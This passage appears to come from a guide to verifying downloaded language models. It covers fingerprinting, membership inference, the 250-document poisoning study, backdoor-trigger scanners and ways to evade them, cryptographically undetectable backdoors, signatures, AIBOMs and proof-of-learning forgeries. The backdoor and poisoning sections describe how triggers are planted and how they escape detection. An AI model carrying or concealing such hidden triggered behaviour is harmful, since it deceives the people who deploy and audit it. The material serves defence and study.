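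*modelDNA* (2026) describes a faster comparison that reads only a sample of each model's weights. It gives a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.9 or above counts as a relationship. The method found no false relationships in 107 cases. The lowest score for a true relationship was 0.94, for the official chat version of Google's Gemma 2B. But a method with a 1% error rate would have about a one in three chance of making no mistakes in 107 cases, so comparing a model with thousands of others may still produce some false matches.

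modelDNA was less reliable at identifying how the models were related. It classified one fine-tuned version of Llama 2-7B as a copy in another number format because fine-tuning had changed the model so little. It placed a merged model, made by combining several fine-tuned ones, in the right family but did not identify it as a merger.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its weights without changing its answers. The fingerprint in *SELF* (2025) withstands this because it uses singular values, numbers that summarise a grid of weights and stay the same when its rows or columns are reordered. It identified models derived from Llama 2-7B by fine-tuning or pruning (removing some weights), including some fine-tuned models that an older fingerprint missed. It also matched a merged model, EvoLLM-jp-7B, to the models it was made from.

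If the suspected parent's weights aren't public, the receiver can compare the two models' outputs instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives both models random prompts and checks whether their next-token predictions agree more often than those of unrelated control models.

If the weights match Llama 2, the receiver has a good idea of most of the model's history, because Meta has published how it trained Llama 2. The match does not show what the fine-tuner added, and the receiver needs a candidate parent in mind before comparing weights.

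### Whether a text was in the training data

A model usually predicts a text it has trained on slightly better than it otherwise would. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as giving the text a score and answering yes if the score is above a threshold. Most methods calculate the score from the probability the model gives each token, which anyone with the weights can obtain by running the model.

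A common phrase is easy to predict even if the model never saw it in training, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a text was in the training data. The strongest methods correct for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the model being tested resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried this on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The method worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one that wasn't in it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who receives a shared model would also need to train a set of comparable models to use this method,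 which few can afford.

Another method needs only the text that a model writes. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports that on commercial models it caught 42% of training texts on average while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts. If a publisher checked 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data, only about 8% of the articles it flagged would be training texts, because false alarms outnumber rare hits, as with pickle scanners. The 42% is also hard to verify because companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders must assume which texts were in it. For this reason, *OLMo-Detect* uses OLMo 2, whose full training data is public.

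It can be unclear what counts as being in a model's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts in it, and that a paraphrase in the data can contain the same sensitive information as the original without matching it.

The best evidence that a text was in a model's training data is that the model can recite it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly the whole book word for word. This is very unlikely unless the text was in the training data, probably many times over. A book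 that a model can't recite may still have been in the data.

### Working back to the training data

A more ambitious approach is to start from the weights and look for the training data. Subtracting the toy network's old weights from its new ones gives exactly the thirteen changes in the table above. Someone with both versions could calculate the changes that other examples would cause and keep the examples whose changes match best.

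Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, apply a similar idea to language models. They take the weights from before and after fine-tuning and search a large public text collection for the documents that best explain the difference. They then train a new model on those documents:

| Task | Random documents | Documents chosen from the weights | Benchmark model |
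|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles by topic (accuracy, higher is better) | 65% | 80% | 88% |
| Modelling web documents (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The chosen documents closed about two thirds of the gap on the first task and three quarters on the second. But the method finds documents that would train a similar model, not necessarily the ones the trainer used. A thousand other sports reports might have taught the classifier the same thing.

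Other methods describe the fine-tuning data more roughly. *WARP* (2026) estimates the mix of subject areas in that data, but requires labelled samples from the same source as well as the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model is more likely to predict. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a small add-on that lets a fine-tuned model describe in words how it has changed.

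All four methods need the base model. For a model trained from scratch, the equivalent would be its random starting weights, which publishers rarely release.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

So far the receiver has known what to look for, such as a particular parent or text. With a backdoor, the receiver usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses the term model poisoning for an attack that puts such hidden behaviour into the weights during training.

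Attackers can poison a model without touching the model file, because large language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document had a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

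With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents made up very different shares of the training data:

| Model | Training text | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
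| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they found the same pattern for switching from English to German and, during fine-tuning, for obeying harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

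If the result holds for released models, an honest publisher could unknowingly distribute a model with a backdoor. The publisher's good reputation would then be little help to the receiver.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Three recent papers test ways of finding a trigger with no hint of what it is. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner built at Microsoft that runs the model and observes its internal calculations. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads the weights without running the suspect model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that uses only prompts and answers, feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt.

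| Method | What it needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | the model files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | the weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it | 14 of 14 | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | answers to prompts | a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, but none in one of six models | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |

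Microsoft's scanner relies on poisoned models memorising their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text from there 510 times, with different settings. Poisoned models often write out their poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these outputs and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It keeps the ten whose effects are most like a trigger's, such as making the answer unusually predictable and very different from the normal one. It then checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour.

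The researchers say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final check used a separate measure for each of the two behaviours they had trained into their models, fixed outputs and insecure code. Any other behaviour would need a new measure. They also looked mainly at fixed triggers, such as a specific string, and note that a trigger can instead depend on context.

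A check in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggests that this is a serious limit. The researchers took a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter and had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. They used one setting instead of 510, so this was not a full test of the scanner, but it is hard to search for a trigger that almost never appears. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour and tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

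Khilar's method looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model handles unusually strongly. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. This is not enough on its own, because two harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. So the method also scores several clean fine-tuned models and looks for the token that stands out most in the suspect:

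standard score = (suspect's score − average clean score) ÷ spread of the clean scores

In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" triggered the model to agree with a user's wrong answer, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. But the 14 models had well under a billion weights each and had learned an artificial task. Khilar also found ways for an attacker to avoid detection. After all the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so these weights contain a trace of the trigger but not the backdoor's mechanism.

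Similarly, in *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who already knew the triggers found internal features that detected them almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the model's response.

The false-alarm figures come from very few clean models. A method that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still clear 13 clean models in a row about a quarter of the time, and six in a row about half the time. The 0.17% rate for prompting is per attempt, so 200 attempts would have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. Both false alarms in the study came from the same model, Llama-3.2.

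The US intelligence research agency IARPA began TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, in 2019. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when there were clean models to compare them with, and was much less effective on large ones. Running the model to search for the backdoor's trigger was arguably the most successful approach. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem and say that nobody can yet be sure of completely removing a backdoor after finding it.

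### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may improve these results, but no practical test can detect certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on sample applications, but the company may have added a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits.

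They prove two results, which differ in the models they cover and in what the tester can see:

| | Tester can only query the model | Tester has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | certain lattice problems are hard, or, for a second type of network, a problem called sparse PCA |
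| Guarantee | no efficient test can find an input where the backdoored model differs from the original | no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one |

The first construction adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model treats part of the input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the key will practically never produce a valid signature, so the model appears normal. Someone with the weights might notice the check, which the researchers made no effort to hide, but still could not produce an input that passes it.

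The second result is more relevant to someone with a weights file. It covers networks that calculate

answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input. The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer follows the training procedure exactly, but takes the "random" numbers from a special distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. The researchers prove that telling these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which are also the basis of many new encryption methods.

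This second theorem covers only small classifiers whose first layer stays fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts every layer. The researchers call their construction a proof of concept. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops related theory for deeper networks. None of this is evidence that a particular model on a hub has such a backdoor, but a receiver can't treat a lack of test findings as proof that a model is clean, however good the tests become.

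Backdoors that come only from poisoned data are easier to analyse in principle. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who installs a trigger rule by training the model on examples labelled "trigger" or "not trigger". If the attack works, the model has learned the rule well enough to apply it correctly to new inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails.

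This does not contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the attacker manipulates the random numbers or builds the model directly. It also doesn't help most people who download a model, because they have no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko says defenders usually get them from deliberate attack tests or from investigating an incident, by which time they already know that something is wrong.

### What a set of test prompts can rule out

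A receiver can run a model to see what it does. Suppose they try 3,000 prompts from ordinary use and every answer is acceptable. If the model failed on one such prompt in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The receiver can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than one prompt in 1,000, as long as future prompts resemble the test prompts.

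Ordinary prompts almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, someone could test every one-token trigger in front of a single question with 50,000 prompts. But there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, far too many to try.

The search is sometimes easier than this number suggests, because models can respond to an incomplete trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a small poisoned model one token of its five-token trigger, the backdoor activated about half the time. Models varied in how much of the trigger they needed, with no clear link to model size, and the researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

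Inspecting the weights doesn't require guessing the right prompt, but it finds only the kinds of traces the method is designed to detect, and it usually needs a trusted base model for comparison. A suspicious pattern in the weights is a reason to investigate, whereas a prompt that reliably makes the model misbehave is something anyone with the same weights can check. A receiver who finds such a prompt should save its exact text and the file's hash so that others can repeat the test on the same model.

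## Checking where a model came from

A model's weights seldom show who trained it or on what data, so the receiver needs records from outside the file. Some records prove a single fact almost beyond doubt, such as that two files are identical. Others describe the model's whole history, but the receiver usually has to trust the publisher that they are accurate.

### Hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the receiver's copy has the same hash as the publisher's, the two files are identical.

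Two files with different hashes can hold the same weights. For example, adding a line of metadata to the toy network's safetensors header changes the file's hash but none of its thirteen weights.

A hash is useful only if the receiver gets the expected value from somewhere safe. If the hash is on the same page as the file, someone who takes over the account can replace both. The publisher's website is a better source, and so is a hash that the receiver wrote down earlier. For example, anyone who had recorded the hash of a Mir2k model before 26 November would have noticed that the file changed when the account replaced the model's chat template.

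### Signatures

A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a particular private key. The publisher signs the file with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that one signature covers all of a model's files, including its weights, configuration and tokenizer. Covering every file matters because an attacker can do harm by changing only the configuration or the template.

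The publisher can use an ordinary key or a company certificate, but then has to keep the private key secret for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by tying the signature to an account the publisher already has:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. List the files | the signing program computes the hash of every file and writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest |
| 2. Log in | the publisher logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or GitHub |
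| 3. Get a certificate | Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a newly made key |
| 4. Sign | the program signs the manifest with the new private key, which it then throws away |
| 5. Record | Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that anyone can search |

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the program puts the manifest and signature into a single file beside the model, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

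To check the model, the receiver's program recomputes all the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the receiver must also enter the identity that supposedly signed the model and the service that vouches for that identity. The person who uploaded goober2, the model with a reverse shell, could have signed it correctly under the name baller423, and the signature would have passed for anyone who expected baller423. To check a model safely, the receiver has to know from another source which address the real publisher uses.

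Adoption is still limited. NVIDIA signs every model in its own hub, the NGC Catalog. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle as a hub that has integrated the format, but describes the integration as a prototype, in which Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload. Hugging Face lets users sign their changes to a repository, but does not require it.

Signing at upload is convenient, but it protects the model only from then on. If someone swaps the weights on the publisher's server after training, the hub will sign the swapped weights. OpenSSF notes that hubs in general give no indication of whether an uploaded model matches what the trainer intended. A publisher can protect the model earlier by signing it on the machine that trained it, as soon as training ends.

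A valid signature also does not verify how the model was trained. An honest publisher who unknowingly trained on web data containing 250 poisoned documents would still sign the resulting model.

### Model cards

People usually read about a model's training in its model card, a page of text in the repository. A card can describe the training data, intended uses, test results and known limitations. Hugging Face requires none of this, and no outside body routinely checks what the author wrote.

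Many models have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a census of Hugging Face, found cards for 67% of models. It counted 1.2 million cards, with a median length of about 238 words, and one was 11 characters long.

Model cards cover some subjects more often than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found the architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in more than 90% of them, and uses to avoid in about 60%. The receiver should be cautious about any test results in a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) summarises earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance publishers claim and the performance others measure.

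### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. Companies use it to check, for example, whether they run a library with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the main formats, including SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. Both have begun to add fields for AI.

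Neither format guarantees much information about training. The four required fields in a widely used CycloneDX scoring tool are the name of the format, its version, a serial number and the version of the document. A bill of materials can include all four and omit the training data. Software can check whether the document is well formed, but not whether the information in it is true.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of this information Hugging Face models provide. They took the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, used OWASP's tool to generate a bill of materials for each from its repository, and counted the fields that the tool could fill in:

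| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |

About three in five of these models did not name a dataset in a form the tool could find. Among models with a paper, 65% named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest.

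The tool also gives each model a completeness score, which averaged 54 out of 100 but makes the documentation look better than it is. Every model gets 20 points for the required fields, and nearly every model gets another 8 for basic metadata that the tool can always fill in. In the model card category, which covers most of the information about training and limitations, the average model had 19.5% of the fields. The 269 models with the top score of 68.7 were mostly well-known language models and quantised copies of them, many in GGUF, so a stranger's copy can score as well as an original.

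Some fields may be empty because the tool missed the information. It found no evaluation metrics or intended uses in any of the 97,940 repositories, while *AI Transparency Atlas* found metrics in more than 90 of 100 cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Several fields that were always empty, such as `informationAboutTraining`, have SPDX names, but the tool writes CycloneDX, so it may never have been able to fill them. The true share of models that name their data is probably somewhat higher than 39%, because authors may mention a dataset in prose that the tool does not recognise.

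A bill of materials is stronger evidence when the publisher links it to particular files. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes including identifiers and hashes instead of the data itself, because a hospital, for example, cannot publish its patients' records. An auditor who later sees the records can compute their hash and confirm that the hospital has not replaced them. This does not prove that the hospital trained the model on those records.

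Other systems create the record during training, so it doesn't depend on the author's memory. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials as the model trains, and AICert, which uses special hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. The receiver still has to trust the hardware or the operator of the training machine.

### The EU's training-data summary

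For some models the law requires a description of the data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form:

| Training data | What the provider must publish |
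|---|---|
| All text | one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | a name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
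| Web pages the provider collected | the crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data from users | whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Text or images made by other AI models | the names of those models |

Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider must also give the latest date on which it collected data and describe how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

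The summary is too coarse to identify a model's training data exactly. A model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 9 trillion fall in the same size range, and providers do not have to give the mix of sources or list individual works. The Commission allows this because the law also protects trade secrets. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from Open Future, a group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, argues that the broad ranges leave out the information needed to hold providers to account.

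The Commission's AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the data. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the office can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

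Researchers in Ireland grade the summaries against the template. On 7 August 2026 they had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 were missing, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Their later tally, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries and 46 models without one. These are some of the grades:

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
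|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The August review found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version they used. Each version contains different pages, so the name alone doesn't show which pages a model trained on. None of the providers listed the websites they crawled themselves, although the template requires it. The researchers cannot see the training data either, so the grades measure only how well a provider filled in the form.

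The AI Office has sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.

Most fine-tuned models on a hub will never have such a summary, because only providers of general-purpose models have to write one. If a fine-tuner counts as a provider, the summary has to cover only the added data and name the model it started from.

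### How much data an "open source" model must disclose

Anyone with the training data and code could search the data for poisoned examples and repeat the training. Some research groups publish both. EleutherAI released its Pythia language models with the data, the order in which it was used, the code, and 154 checkpoints for each model. Most publishers who call their models open source release only the weights and some code for running them.

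The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. For a model to qualify, its publisher has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and information about the data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The publisher has to list the datasets that are publicly available or for sale and describe the rest, but does not have to release any data.

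Defenders of the definition point out that some data cannot legally be shared. Medical records are private, and a text that anyone may copy in one country can be under copyright in another. They argue that if the definition required all the data, a hospital could never publish an open-source model, and open-source AI would be limited to the few subjects with freely shareable data.

Critics reply that training data is to a model what source code is to a program, and that people cannot properly study or change a model without it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free-software projects, said that the definition erodes the meaning of "open source". The Free Software Foundation holds that a machine-learning program is free only if its training data is free too, though it accepts that withholding personal data can be morally justified. Meta, by contrast, calls its Llama models open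 source although they fail the definition, and it disputed that there is a single definition for AI.

For tracing a model's origin, the critics have the better argument. If a skilled person builds a "substantially equivalent" system from the publisher's description, that shows the description is usable, but it doesn't prove the publisher's weights came from the data described. The publisher could have added 250 poisoned documents to the training data and left them out of the description, and the equivalent system would perform just as well on ordinary tests. The defenders are right that some data has to stay private, but a publisher can still let an independent auditor examine that data under confidentiality.

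### Repeating the training

The most direct check is to retrain the model with the published code and data, then compare the resulting weights with the published ones. They are unlikely to match exactly even if the publisher is honest.

One reason is the order of the examples. Take a model with a single weight that starts at 0 and multiplies its input by that weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error, as in the earlier example, training on two examples gives:

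| Order | After one example | After both |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 with answer 1, then input 2 with answer 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| input 2 with answer 0, then input 1 with answer 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Training on the same data can produce different weights, so the receiver also needs the exact order of the examples, the starting weights and every random choice made during training.

Another reason is rounding. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the total:

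- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 0.14 = 0.14
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 0.14) = 0

In the second line, the computer rounds −100,000,000 + 0.14 back to −100,000,000. Most rounding differences are far smaller. A graphics processor splits each long sum among many units that may finish in a different order every time, so two runs of the same program on the same chip can give slightly different results. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the differences can grow over a long run. Changing the chip, the PyTorch version or the number of machines adds more. PyTorch has a setting that prevents many of these differences, but it slows training and does not guarantee the same result on different hardware.

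The receiver therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a dishonest publisher can hide changes smaller than that. Repeating the training of a large language model also costs as much as the original training.

### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a cheaper check, in which the verifier repeats only some parts of the training. The trainer keeps the following:

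- the training data
- the weights at regular intervals, for example every 1,000 steps
- a list of the examples that the program used between each pair of checkpoints

The verifier picks one of the checkpoints, trains from it for 1,000 steps on the listed examples, and measures how far the result is from the trainer's next checkpoint. If the distance is below a limit set in advance to allow for rounding, that segment passes.

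Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier checks 30 at random, at about 3% of the cost of the original training. The chance of finding a false segment is 1 − (1 − f)³⁰, where f is the share of segments that are false:

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 30 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 500 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

This check works well against someone who never trained the model and invented most of the record, but badly against someone who trained it honestly except for changing the weights by hand between two checkpoints.

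The checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. Each must include the optimiser's state so that the verifier can continue the training correctly, and a thousand of them would take 84 terabytes for the 7-billion-weight model described earlier.

Researchers soon found ways to forge such records. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who has the finished weights but did not do the training. The attacker invents intermediate checkpoints, then adjusts the training examples until the verifier's calculation from one checkpoint lands close enough to the next. This works because the verifier allows for rounding differences. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) shows that when the verifier checks only a subset of the updates, an attacker can steer it to updates that will pass. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists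 the overhead for large models and resistance to such forgeries as unsolved problems.

*SciCheck* (2026) addresses the problem of predictable checks. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer combines the hashes of all that pass's checkpoints into one hash and posts it on a public ledger. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, then determines which segments the verifier will check. The trainer can no longer alter the checkpoints for those segments and can delete the others. This saves storage when a model is trained on the same data many times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their data about once, so their trainers would have to publish hashes more often to benefit.

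The researchers acknowledge a weakness in drawing a fixed number of checks one pass at a time, presumably because a trainer who has seen all the checks drawn knows that the rest of the run won't be checked.

A record that passes every check is evidence, but not proof, that the weights came from the listed data, because a forged record may also pass and random checks can miss a few false segments. An honest record does not rule out a backdoor, because training on poisoned examples also reproduces correctly. The verifier therefore has to examine the data as well.

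### A worked example

Imagine that a small company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to answer questions about medicines, and publishes the result on Hugging Face. It used 20,000 questions and answers. A stranger who downloads the model can set out what the records establish:

| Question | Record that answers it | What the stranger does | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
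| Is this the file the company released? | hash | compares it with the hash on the company's website | nothing, if the website is really the company's |
| Who published it? | signature | verifies it against the company's known address | whether someone else was using the company's account |
| Which model did it start from? | the base model named in the card or bill of materials | compares the weights with Meta's | whether another fine-tuned Llama came in between |
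| On what data did it train? | the 20,000 examples and the training script | repeats the fine-tuning | what Meta trained the base model on |
| Is it free of backdoors? | none | reads the examples and tests the model | triggers the tests did not include, and poisoned text in Meta's data |

Repeating the training is realistic here because the fine-tuning took 3,750 steps (three passes through the data at 16 examples per step), which would take hours on suitable hardware. The stranger's weights will differ slightly from the company's, but the two fine-tuned models should be much closer to each other than either is to the base model. If they are not, the company probably used different data or settings.

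Meta's training data for Llama 3.1 remains unknown. The model came out in July 2024, so Meta does not have to publish an EU summary of the data until August 2027, and that summary will not list individual documents. The last row therefore remains unanswered, however careful the company was.

### What a publisher should release

A publisher who wants strangers to be able to fill in such a table should release:

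- the weights as safetensors, with the hash of every file on a website separate from the hub
- a signature over the whole folder, made when training ended, and a public note of the identity that signs the publisher's models
- the exact name, version and hash of the base model
- the training data, or its hash and a detailed description if it has to stay private
- the training script with its library versions, random seeds, example order and logs
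- a few checkpoints from the run, including the optimiser's state
- the number of models the publisher trained and how it chose this one

The signature, the hashes and the name of the base model take only minutes to produce. They show who published the file and help the receiver confirm what it was built on. The data and script take more preparation, mostly because the publisher has to make sure they contain no personal information. Someone fine-tuning a model on a modest dataset could release everything on the list. A company that trains a large model from scratch could at least release the script and logs, keep enough checkpoints for an auditor to recompute parts of the run, and publish the checkpoints' hashes during training.
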